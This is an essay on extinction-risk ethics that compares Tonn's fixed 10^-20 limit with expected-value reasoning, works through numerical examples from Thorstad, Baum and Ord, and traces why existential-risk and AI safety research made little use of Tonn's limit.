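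Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. The cut is worth less when the risk is high because people who escape extinction in a dangerous world will probably suffer it soon afterwards.

The model greatly changes the result of Bostrom's 2013 example. If a billion people are alive at any time and each lives a hundred years, each century contains a billion lives. The table shows the effect of reducing this century's risk by 10^-8 for that population, under four assumptions about later risks.

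| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved by a 10^-8 reduction this century |
|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 50 |
| 20% in this century and the next, then 0.1% per century | about 8,000 |
| 20% in this century and the next, then none for the rest of the billion years | about 80 million |
| No risk after this century | about 100 million |

Bostrom's figure of a hundred million holds only if humanity is almost perfectly safe once it survives the present danger. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argued that Bostrom's reduction looks small only because it applies to the cumulative risk over a billion years. Humanity would need a constant risk below about two in a million per century to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long. Many writers who want to reduce existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand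 times higher.

Thorstad also recalculated Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the benefits of spending $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes. They had assumed that the money would reduce the risk of such catastrophes by 1%, and that a population of ten billion would survive for another million years if none occurred. One version of their model gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the spending would reduce the biological risk only in this century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimated that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

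More generous assumptions did not raise the value of reducing risk much while the risk stayed at 20%. If a century's value grew in proportion to the square of its number, reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be worth less than five centuries. Without that growth, reducing the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

### Whether the danger will pass

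The most promising reply is that humanity faces an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the time of perils. Many people who estimate high risks today attribute them to new technologies that humanity has not yet learned to control.

Thorstad agreed that such a fall in risk could restore the enormous value of reducing it now, if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during this period and 0.1% afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, but only about three if it lasts ten. If it lasts fifty, the reduction is worth a tenth of a century, as in the simple model. Thorstad compared these cases to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life will follow,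 it makes sense to spend heavily on survival. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

Bostrom's 2013 paper gives several reasons to expect the risk to fall. A disaster on one planet could not kill everyone once people had self-sustaining colonies elsewhere. A civilisation that had developed nearly all possible technologies would have fewer dangerous ones left to discover. It would also have superintelligent advice, which could help it foresee and prevent dangers. These are good reasons to think a very advanced civilisation would be safer, but they do not show that humanity will become one within a century or two. The point about colonies also applies only to disasters that cannot spread between planets.

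Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser by acquiring collective virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thought this too vague to support a prediction that risk would fall greatly. He argued that a government that already serves 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it served everyone. That is a large increase, but the argument depends on risk falling by a much larger factor.

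Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they become richer, because additional consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose. In his model, this spending can eventually drive the risk of extinction towards zero. Thorstad considered this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but objected that Aschenbrenner made consumption the source of danger, whereas most people worried about extinction blame technology. Safety technologies can also create risks, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could direct one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result requires societies to spend the best possible amount on safety, but governments have good reason to let others pay.

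In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad set aside the important reply that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by helping a single world authority manage every other risk. He thought assessing this possibility raised too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. His case is therefore incomplete against people who expect such a system soon, and they are among those with the most reason to believe the danger will be short.

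Much of Bostrom's conclusion holds even without confidence that the danger will pass. If there is a 1% chance that extinction risk will disappear after two centuries at 20% per century, a 10^-8 reduction now saves about 800,000 lives in expectation, compared with 50 if the risk never falls. Almost all of that benefit comes from the 1% chance. Some philosophers regard this as a fault in expected-value reasoning, which they call fanaticism, because an enormous benefit determines the decision however unlikely it is.

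## Where limits and expected value disagree

Tonn's limit and Bostrom's calculation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decision. The two cases below use Kent's estimate that 10^17 people will live in the future if humanity survives, and treat Tonn's limit of 10^-20 as annual.

In the first case, physicists propose a one-year experiment that adds a 10^-9 risk of extinction. This is a hundred billion times the limit, so the limit forbids the experiment whatever the physicists might learn from it. Under expected value, a 10^-9 risk to 10^17 lives is an expected loss of 10^8 lives, and the experiment may go ahead only if its expected benefits outweigh that loss. Very few experiments could meet that condition, and the two approaches disagree only about those that do.

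In the second case, a government can cut the risk of extinction for one year from 10^-3 to 9 × 10^-4. The risk exceeds the limit by about 17 orders of magnitude both before and after the cut. Someone who looks only at the limit would find the risk unacceptable both times and couldn't measure what the cut achieved. The cut saves an expected 10^-4 × 10^17 = 10^13 lives, which is more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

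Both expected values depend on which lives one counts and on how long humanity would otherwise last. If the annual risk stayed at 10^-3 in later years, as in Thorstad's objection, humanity would last only about another thousand years on average. At Kent's rate of 10^8 new lives a year, about 10^11 more people would be born in that time.

| Lives counted | Expected loss from the experiment | Expected gain from the cut |
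|---|---|---|
| 10^17 future lives | 10^8 | 10^13 |
| 10^11 future lives, if the annual risk stays at 10^-3 | 100 | 10^7 |
| 8 × 10^9 people alive today | 8 | 800,000 |

The benefit needed to justify the experiment falls from a hundred million lives to a hundred lives if humanity is in constant danger anyway. Expected-value reasoning therefore allows more new risk when the world is already dangerous. The limit rules out the experiment in every row, but only because whoever set the limit had already decided how much was at stake.

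### Whether benefits can offset a risk of extinction

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) considers whether to develop technologies that would greatly improve human life if they worked but could end civilisation if they failed. He compares the choice to Russian roulette. Most people would refuse to play for a million dollars, but someone penniless who could not afford treatment for a serious illness might agree. On this view, the acceptable risk depends on how bad life would be without the technology, so no single limit could suit every situation.

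One of Baum's examples is stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting particles high in the atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped them, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were already struggling with that disaster, perhaps killing everyone. Baum thinks it quite plausible that civilisation could endure the worst of ordinary warming but would collapse under this rapid warming. In that case, he argues, it may be best not to use geoengineering, however painful the warming and however unlikely the interruption.

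This is stricter than Tonn's limit, since no probability above zero would be low enough. But it holds only if ordinary warming cannot end civilisation. Baum describes warming so severe that people across much of the world would sometimes die without air conditioning. If warming has even a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation, abstaining is also a risk, and people have to compare the two.

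Baum makes this comparison explicitly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Suppose an AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from other causes if it isn't launched. Both options exceed any limit near Tonn's. If a successful AGI would remove the other dangers, launching it has the higher expected value, because it raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. Waiting for a safer design could be better than either option, and a limit at least encourages people to look for one.

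In another of Baum's cases, the AGI has a 51% chance of doubling the population, with no loss in quality of life, and a 49% chance of killing everyone. The expected population rises by 2%, so someone who maximises it would accept. That person would also accept the same gamble ten times in a row, which would leave humanity with about a 1 in 840 chance of surviving, with a population 1,024 times as large. It is hard to defend a rule that almost guarantees extinction for the sake of a larger expected population, and this is a strong reason to refuse some trades altogether.

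The two AGI cases differ in what people gain by taking the risk. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson 2025) argues that exposing people to great harm without their consent is especially hard to justify when others receive only a "pure benefit", one that does not reduce anything bad. A driver may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to get an injured passenger to hospital, but not to intensify someone's pleasure. Knutsson is mainly concerned with extreme suffering, and would also restrict efforts to prevent extinction if they made such suffering more likely, but his distinction still applies to the AGI cases. Launching an AGI to escape a 60% chance of extinction reduces something bad, while doubling the number of happy people may be a pure benefit.

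A complete ban on offsetting also has unattractive results. Suppose a vaccine would save ten million lives this year and carries a 10^-19 risk of extinction. The expected loss is a hundredth of a life, but the risk is ten times Tonn's limit, so the ban would rule out the vaccine. Few people would accept ten million deaths to avoid that risk.

Defenders of a limit can answer that benefits are easy to invent. The physicists in the first worked case might claim a one-in-a-million chance of a discovery that would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 500. That chance would be worth 2 × 10^8 lives in expectation, twice the benefit required to justify the experiment, and nobody could check the claim. A limit prevents people from justifying a danger this way, but it sometimes also forbids a vaccine with real benefits.

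Evidence could settle part of this dispute by showing whether an activity lowers the total risk of extinction compared with every available alternative. If it does, people who want humanity to survive have reason to permit it, and a limit on the net change in risk would allow it. Whether health or wealth for some people can justify a small added risk to everyone is a moral question.

### Whether a limit should cover natural risk

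A limit on the total risk of extinction gives little guidance if natural hazards already exceed it. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how high the annual natural risk could be without making it very unlikely that humans would have survived this long.

| Record of survival | Annual natural risk | Chance of surviving that long at this risk |
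|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | about one in a million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | about 1 in 10 |

The risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer survival record of our ancestors suggests that it is below 1 in 870,000, if modern humans face the same risks they did.

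Humanity's long record of survival is evidence of a low extinction risk, even though nobody would be here to examine the record if humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias matters, using several models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. If the extinction rate were very high, only species that developed science unusually fast would live to study their past, and their records would be short. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. The record becomes uninformative only if science almost always takes a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which they thought implausible.

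These are upper bounds, so they do not rule out a natural risk below 10^-20, but other evidence makes a higher risk very likely. Some fossil studies put the median extinction rate of mammals as high as 1.8 per million species-years, or 1.8 × 10^-6 a year for each species. Humans should be safer than most mammals because they live almost everywhere and eat a varied diet. But a species a billion times safer would still face nearly 200,000 times the risk that Tonn allows. Kent's asteroid figure also suggests that the natural risk is above Tonn's limit.

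Every generation, however careful, would thus exceed a limit of 10^-20 on total risk. The obvious remedy is to apply the limit only to risks that people create, since a laboratory is responsible for endangering everyone but nobody is responsible for an asteroid. This narrower limit can also guide action, because people can decline to run an experiment.

Not all of Tonn's obligations support the restriction. Fairness may well concern only what one generation does to another. But the obligations to preserve humanity's options and to continue its unfinished work apply to an asteroid as much as to a nuclear war, since either would completely end both. Anyone who accepts these two obligations has as much reason to deflect an asteroid, if they could do it cheaply, as to prevent a war they could prevent.

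Many dangers also have both natural and human causes. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, modern travel can spread a natural disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. An assessor would have to decide how much of each risk to count towards the limit.

Applying the limit only to human-made risks can make people less safe. Suppose a system for deflecting asteroids lowers the annual risk of extinction by 10^-9, but the chance of someone misusing it to cause extinction is 10^-12. The system would break the limit because the risk it creates is a hundred million times too high, although it prevents a thousand times as much risk as it adds.

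A limit on the net increase in risk would allow the deflection system and still forbid the collider, but it requires a baseline. With funding from the Lone Signal project, Baum assessed the risk of sending its messages to possible extraterrestrials. He found no significant risk because the transmissions were no stronger than the radio and television signals already leaking into space. That comparison is reasonable for one more signal, but its baseline is leakage that people also create.

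Small increases can also add up. If each of a million new activities a year adds 10^-20 to the risk, together they add 10^-14. A society that wanted to keep the total increase within 10^-20 would have to decide how to divide that amount among the activities, and the natural way to decide would be to compare their benefits.

Someone who uses expected value can treat natural and human-made risks alike. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that reducing natural risks may still be worth the cost, depending on how much people value future generations, but that limited funds might do more against human-made risks. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If only 0.1% of nuclear wars cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural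 risk.

This disagreement is about whether failing to prevent human extinction is as bad as causing it. People who see no moral difference will want to reduce whichever risk is cheapest to reduce, while those who think causing extinction is worse can accept a strict limit on new dangers and still support asteroid defence for other reasons. More data on asteroids or volcanoes would hardly affect the disagreement, because no plausible finding would bring the natural risk down to 10^-20.

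### Whether anyone could verify 10^-20

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a formula for a problem that Bostrom also raised, that the argument behind a very low estimate may be mistaken. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The probability of catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report provides only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The second term covers the possibility that the argument is unsound.

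Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 10^-25, well within Tonn's limit. A careful reader thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw adds 10^-4 × 10^-6, or 10^-10, to the report's figure, so the reader's estimate is about 10^-10, ten billion times the limit. If a new calculation lowered the report's figure to 10^-40, the reader's estimate would still be about 10^-10.

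Serious flaws in scientific papers are common enough to make such doubts reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova argument for the Brookhaven collider's safety had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

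The theory, the model or the calculation can be wrong. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

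The collider arguments also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, five years after the Brookhaven collider began running. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can observe only a world that has survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 10^-12 a year. That was reassuring, but the bound was still a hundred million times Tonn's limit.

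Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the probability that six arguments all fail is 10^-18. If there is then a 1% chance of catastrophe, the risk from failed arguments is 10^-20. But the arguments might share a mistake. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of an error that defeats all six, the risk is at least 10^-8, and adding more arguments with the same weakness cannot lower it.

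Such shared mistakes do happen. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's machine near Geneva, failed in a test in 2007. Its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had not caught the error. The argument that the collider could not produce a dangerous black hole also changed repeatedly. Physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but two teams showed in 2001 that this one might. CERN then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate. After a prominent physicist questioned that theory in 2004, CERN commissioned new work that also used observations of dense stars.

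Johnson takes this history as a sign that the collider's supporters may have been looking for arguments to fit their conclusion. Ord and colleagues saw the final version as a stronger case because it offered several arguments, each a backup in case the earlier ones failed. Both assessments can be right. Abandoning a weak argument improves the case for safety, but two changes of argument in a decade also suggest that the next one could fail.

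Very small probabilities can sometimes be estimated. Ord and colleagues point out that nobody could run a lottery without predicting probabilities below one in a million. The chance of guessing a random 20-digit number is exactly 10^-20 if every digit is equally likely. But someone who guessed correctly would suspect that the machine was faulty or rigged, because either is far more likely than a lucky guess. The risk from a new experiment is even harder to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong.

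One objection is that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so the world seems just as likely to end if nobody drops the pencil, and the expected losses balance. This reply works for expected value because it compares dropping the pencil with not dropping it. A limit on the risk of each action taken separately would still forbid dropping the pencil, but a limit on the net increase in risk would allow it if the two risks differed by no more than 10^-20.

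*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, answers a related objection called Pascal's mugging. The objection is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the possible disaster is large enough, anyone could stop any activity by describing a terrible enough outcome. It responds that claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That may be enough for AI, but it does not help defend a limit of 10^-20, which is meant to rule out tiny probabilities.

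Expected value estimates face the same difficulty because they also depend on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea of this number. In the example above, the estimated risk of 10^-10 implies an expected loss of ten million lives. If the chance of catastrophe after a failed argument were 10^-12 instead of 10^-6, the expected loss would be ten lives. The advantage of expected value is that people can still act on a rough estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* observes that engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on, and that people must work with rough probabilities when doing nothing is itself a choice.

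Further research is unlikely to verify a figure of 10^-20 for a new technology. A defender of the limit could instead turn it into a rule about evidence, such as allowing an experiment only if nobody has found a plausible route to disaster and several independent arguments support its safety. Ord and colleagues, like Kent, recommend a separate team of devil's advocates that exchanges repeated rounds of criticism with the assessors. A project could pass or fail such a rule in practice, but passing would not show that its risk was below 10^-20.

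### Whom the duty protects

The case for both approaches rests mostly on people who will never live if humanity dies out, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can owe such people anything. The problem is especially clear in contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In T. M. Scanlon's version, people may reject a principle only because of what it means for individuals, and not because the world as a whole would be worse.

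In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) uses contractualism to explain how a risky policy can wrong people in the distant future. He is concerned with people who will exist but whose lives the policy may make much worse. If a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, people who later live nearby can complain, but a policy that causes extinction leaves no later people to do so.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns concludes that preventing people from existing cannot wrong them. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reconstruct her argument in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* before criticising it. On their reconstruction, wronging people means neglecting their interests, and someone who never exists has no interests and bears no burden. Existence is a condition for having interests, not an interest itself. In her view, extinction is wrong because of what it does to people who do exist, such as killing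 them early.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply with an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Being alive can be good for people even if it is not better for them than never existing, since a person who never exists has no level of welfare to compare. Someone with a happy life would be glad to have it, and this gives others a reason to bring that person into existence. Most people accept that there is a reason not to create someone whose life would be unrelieved misery. Anyone who accepts this but rejects the reason to create happy lives has to explain the difference.

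If every possible person could complain about not being born, almost any decision would wrong someone, because even everyday choices affect who is conceived. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that a claim to exist need not be as strong as an existing person's claim to be helped. This avoids the worst of the problem but doesn't establish how weak the claim to exist is, and a limit on extinction risk depends on that.

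Even if possible people have claims, Scanlon's theory gives little support to a figure like 10^-20. Scanlon considers individuals' objections one at a time, so a complaint shared by 10^17 people counts no more against a principle than the same complaint from one person. A contractualist limit would depend on the risk to the person with the strongest objection, much like HSE's limits for individuals.

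Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, use a thought experiment to separate the main positions. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. The same kind of catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. On what they call the equivalence view, the two catastrophes are equally bad. On the further-loss view, World B's is much worse because it also prevents everything that later people would have enjoyed or achieved.

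Kellis and Torres also distinguish between Going Extinct, the process, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. On the equivalence view, only the process matters, so nothing bad or wrong would happen if humanity died out because everyone freely chose to have no children. On the further-loss view, the loss of future lives is the same whether humanity ends through war or childlessness. Kellis and Torres warn that doctors who hold this view might feel drawn to restrict contraception if they thought a falling population endangered the species.

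The choice between these views would change the limit. Someone who holds the equivalence view has no reason to set a special limit for extinction. A limit on events that kill ten billion people would apply equally to both worlds, and a peaceful end to humanity would need no limit. The reconstructed basis for Tonn's figure of 10^-20 is an expected loss of 10^-3 lives a year. Applying that basis only to the eight billion people now alive would allow an annual risk of about 10^-13, ten million times higher.

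Kellis and Torres are not convinced that Being Extinct would be bad. But they think a long future would be good if people's lives were worth living, and that health care should help to secure one, though some sacrifices would be too great. They also expect the most likely forms of extinction to be violent and involuntary, so in practice they want doctors to do more to prevent such catastrophes. They would agree with Tonn about most of the hazards in the 2009 special issue.

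Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them early and painfully. The main difference is that others will outlive them. Some philosophers value this because of the number of good lives to come. Others think people should conserve humanity because it is already valuable, much as they might protect an old forest without wanting as many forests as possible. This second view supports avoiding extinction, but it does not imply that the loss grows with every future life.

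Some philosophers doubt that the future will be good at all, because of human suffering or what people do to animals. This doubt matters more for expected value than for a limit based on keeping options open. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that future lives will be good on balance and a 40% chance that they will be equally bad. The expected value of 10^17 lives falls to a fifth, and the experiment in the first worked case then needs benefits worth 20 million lives instead of 100 million. If the two chances were reversed, extinction would count as a gain in the calculation, but the obligation to let later people choose would still be a reason against extinction.

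Evidence about the future could change these probabilities, but no observation can show whether World B's catastrophe is worse than World A's. Some philosophers recommend weighting each moral view by how likely it is to be right. Someone who gave the further-loss view only a 10% chance would then still count 10^16 lives and find the experiment almost as hard to justify as before. This method favours caution, but it also means that the view with the largest numbers determines the answer in nearly every case, even for people who think that view is probably wrong.

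### Rewriting a limit as an expected-value rule

Limits and expected value agree in many cases. Under both, lowering the risk of extinction is acceptable if it costs nothing, and an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 risk and trivial benefits is unacceptable. A useful activity with a risk of 10^-25 would normally be acceptable under both, since its expected loss is a hundred-millionth of a life.

Limits and expected value agree more closely on new activities, because a limit on them is equivalent to an expected-value rule with a fixed benefit and a fixed number of lives at stake. If an activity's benefit is worth b lives and N future lives are at stake, expected value permits a risk p when p × N is no greater than b, so the highest permissible risk is b/N. If b is 10^-3 and N is 10^17, this is 10^-20, which is Tonn's limit. Someone who applies that limit to every activity therefore acts as if no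 activity were worth more than a thousandth of a life.

Ord and colleagues use the same form of rule for the Large Hadron Collider. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and they count only the 6.5 billion people then alive. The chance of catastrophe must then be below 1.5 × 10^-7. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. Kent had set his thresholds in the same way.

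For risks that already exist, the limit has to reflect the cost of safety. Suppose that holding the annual risk at p costs resources worth 1/p lives each year, so holding it at one in a million costs a million lives' worth. Adding the expected loss of 10^17 × p lives gives a total of 1/p + 10^17 × p, which is smallest when p is about 3 × 10^-9. Reducing the risk below that level costs more than it saves. Holding it at 10^-20 would cost 10^20 lives' worth of resources, a thousand times the 10^17 lives at stake. Safety would have to be 10^23 times cheaper for 10^-20 to be the best level.

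These costs are invented, but realistic ones would change as technology improved, and the best level would change with them. A fixed limit can therefore only approximate expected value, and the vaccine that carries a 10^-19 risk shows how much can be lost by relying on the approximation. Treating the limit as an approximation also omits what many defenders of limits care about. If people have a right to protection from certain risks, the limit should not rise merely because safety has become expensive.

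A person who accepts expected value might still prefer a fixed limit because of who makes the calculations. Johnson notes that all five members of the group CERN set up in 2007 to assess the collider's safety came from CERN's own theory division. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on a safety report, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion", though he also thought that the evidence from cosmic rays answered every new worry. A limit set in advance would stop a laboratory from justifying a danger with generous guesses about the value of its discoveries. It would be much less effective against a laboratory that underestimated the danger, since an estimate of 10^-25 would fall below the limit.

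## Why AI safety made little use of the futurist approach

AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, took little from Tonn. Its concern with extinction came mainly from existential risk studies, a small academic field that compares threats to humanity's survival and future. A limit that developers cannot argue their way around might still seem well suited to AI, because the companies that build AI systems also judge how dangerous they are.

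### How far the neglect went

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) tell the history of existential risk studies up to 2020. They place futures studies in the field's prehistory, through the novelist H. G. Wells, who had written two essays on human extinction before he called for a scientific study of the future in 1902. They mention Tonn only in an endnote on methods, which cites the 2013 comparison he wrote with Stiefel. They discuss neither his limit nor the 2009 special issue.

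Researchers in the field could have found the limit, because the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge lists Tonn's paper on the *All publications* page of its online bibliography. The listing is weak evidence that anyone read the paper, because the compilers used machine learning to help find relevant papers.

In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2024) grouped 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk by how many references they share. Tonn's 2018 paper on obligations to future generations and his 2013 comparison of methods both fall into a group of foundational texts. Tonn was therefore known in the field, even though his limit had little influence there.

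Seth Baum edited a special issue of *Futures* with Tonn in 2015, so he knew Tonn's work better than most people in the field, and he also made more use of it. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, lists Tonn with Bostrom, Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit among the scholars who urged people to prevent catastrophes for the sake of the far future. He also cites a survey by Tonn and colleagues in which people thought that humanity should plan mainly for the next twenty years or so, and he contrasts his own proposals with Tonn and Stiefel's levels of action. He does not use Tonn's work for a numerical limit in any of these cases.

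Bostrom's papers had a far larger audience than most alternatives. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) counted 1,046 Google Scholar citations for his 2002 and 2013 papers together, compared with 24 for a 2018 paper by Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues, one of the few to propose a different framework. The totals exaggerate the difference, because Bostrom's papers had been out for about 19 and 8 years and Liu's for only three. But Bostrom's papers still averaged about 39 citations each per year, compared with 8 for Liu's. Liu's paper, like Tonn's, appeared in *Futures*.

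Beard and Torres do not explain why they leave out Tonn's limit. Documents can show which ideas, donors and journals shaped the field, but any claim that these caused people to neglect Tonn's limit is an inference.

### Bostrom's definition of the danger

By the time Tonn published his limit, Bostrom had defined existential risk and included AI in it. Beard and Torres date the unified field to his 2002 paper, in which he warned that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, a goal that leads it to destroy humanity. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford three years later. Anyone who became interested in extinction because of AI was likely to encounter Bostrom's terms first.

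Tonn's limit does not fit these terms well. Bostrom's 2002 paper divides existential disasters into four classes:

- a "bang", in which intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster;
- a "crunch", in which people live on but can never develop into posthumans, beings with abilities far beyond those of humans today;
- a "shriek", in which some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable;
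- a "whimper", in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything worth valuing.

Of Nick Bostrom's four categories of existential risk (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers), only bangs clearly involve human extinction. A researcher who wanted to prevent all four would need to limit the probability of each, or set a single limit on their combined probability.

A single limit on all existential risk would be very difficult to apply to AI, because refusing a technology can also lead to a crunch, in which humanity survives but can never develop further. Suppose a permanent ban on advanced AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crunch. A limit of 10^-20 on all existential risk would rule out the ban as well as the technology. Tonn applied the limit only to extinction, which would allow the ban if it did not itself endanger survival.

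The early field also had a reason to want dangerous technologies. According to Beard and Torres, its outlook was transhumanist, meaning that its members hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that people give up the most dangerous technologies. Transhumanists needed some of these technologies for their aims, so they had more reason to study how to develop them safely. A limit of 10^-20 would have led to something close to Joy's proposal, since nobody could show that an unfamiliar technology met it.

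Bostrom also doubted that people could refuse a technology for long. In 2009 he conjectured that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that possible technology could provide. If he is right, a laboratory that gives up a project because its risk exceeds a limit may only leave the project to someone else. Researchers who believe this have more reason to make the technology safer than to decide whether it is acceptable. Beard and Torres report that some later researchers have rejected the assumption, and ask why humanity could not stop work on a dangerous form of AI.

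In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Using this definition requires some view of how valuable the future would otherwise be, whereas Tonn could define extinction without one.

Bostrom's influence on the field is the best documented of the possible causes. Cremer and Kemp strongly criticise his approach, but agree with Beard and Torres that the field began with it. This suggests that his definition left little room for Tonn's limit. Publishing first cannot be the whole explanation, because Kent circulated his own limits in 2000, two years before Bostrom's paper, and the field did not form around them.

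### What donors wanted to know

The field grew quickly after 2009 with the help of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. According to Beard and Torres, its members chose between causes by asking how important a problem is, how neglected it is and how tractable it is, meaning how much further effort would achieve.

A donor who uses these criteria may reasonably prefer the smaller of two risks. Suppose one hazard has a 1% chance of causing extinction this century and already receives $1 billion, another has a 0.1% chance and receives $1 million, and each doubling of spending on a hazard cuts its risk by a tenth. An extra $1 million would double the spending on the smaller hazard and lower its risk by 1 in 10,000. The same sum spent on the larger hazard would lower its risk by about 1.5 in a million, less than one-sixtieth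 as much, because it would barely change the total spending.

Tonn's limit gives this donor no help, because both risks are far above it whichever one the donor reduces.

Beard and Torres report that this kind of comparison led many effective altruists to concentrate on AI, even if they did not think it was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. They thought few people were working on how to give a superintelligent machine goals compatible with human values, and that more work might solve the problem. Nuclear security and climate change already received much more attention.

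According to Cremer and Kemp, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million by December 2021 for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk. This was more than the combined total it had given for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness ($99 million) and for projects on global catastrophic risks ($37 million). Effective altruists also supported Bostrom's institute and helped to found new centres, including CSER in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

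Tonn and Stiefel noted that little research existed on how to respond to a risk above the limit. Their six levels of action addressed how much society should sacrifice, but a foundation with $10 million to spend could not have used them to decide whether to fund work on AI or on pandemics.

Baum objected to starting with the question of how much to sacrifice. He thought it more practical to begin with measures that require little sacrifice or that people want for other reasons, such as policies that reduce pollution and save money. He counted giving up a technology among the measures that require large sacrifices and may be justifiable only by their benefits to the far future. A strict limit on extinction risk would push people towards such measures from the start.

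Few people seem willing to make large sacrifices for the far future. Baum cites a study in which people discounted lives saved a century from now at 8% a year, so that saving one life today was worth as much as saving about 2,200 in a hundred years. If the same rate applied over a thousand years, even Kent's 10^17 future lives would be worth far less than one life today. The study did not ask about such long periods, so this calculation only illustrates how little support a limit based on distant generations might have.

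People who worried about AI often did not need to appeal to the far future. Baum classed the dangers of emerging technologies as near-term, and noted that experts saw a significant probability of AI capable of causing a global catastrophe within this century or the next. If an AI system might kill people now alive or their children, ordinary concern for their safety is reason enough to try to prevent it. Tonn's appeal to obligations to later generations would strengthen the case but is not essential to it.

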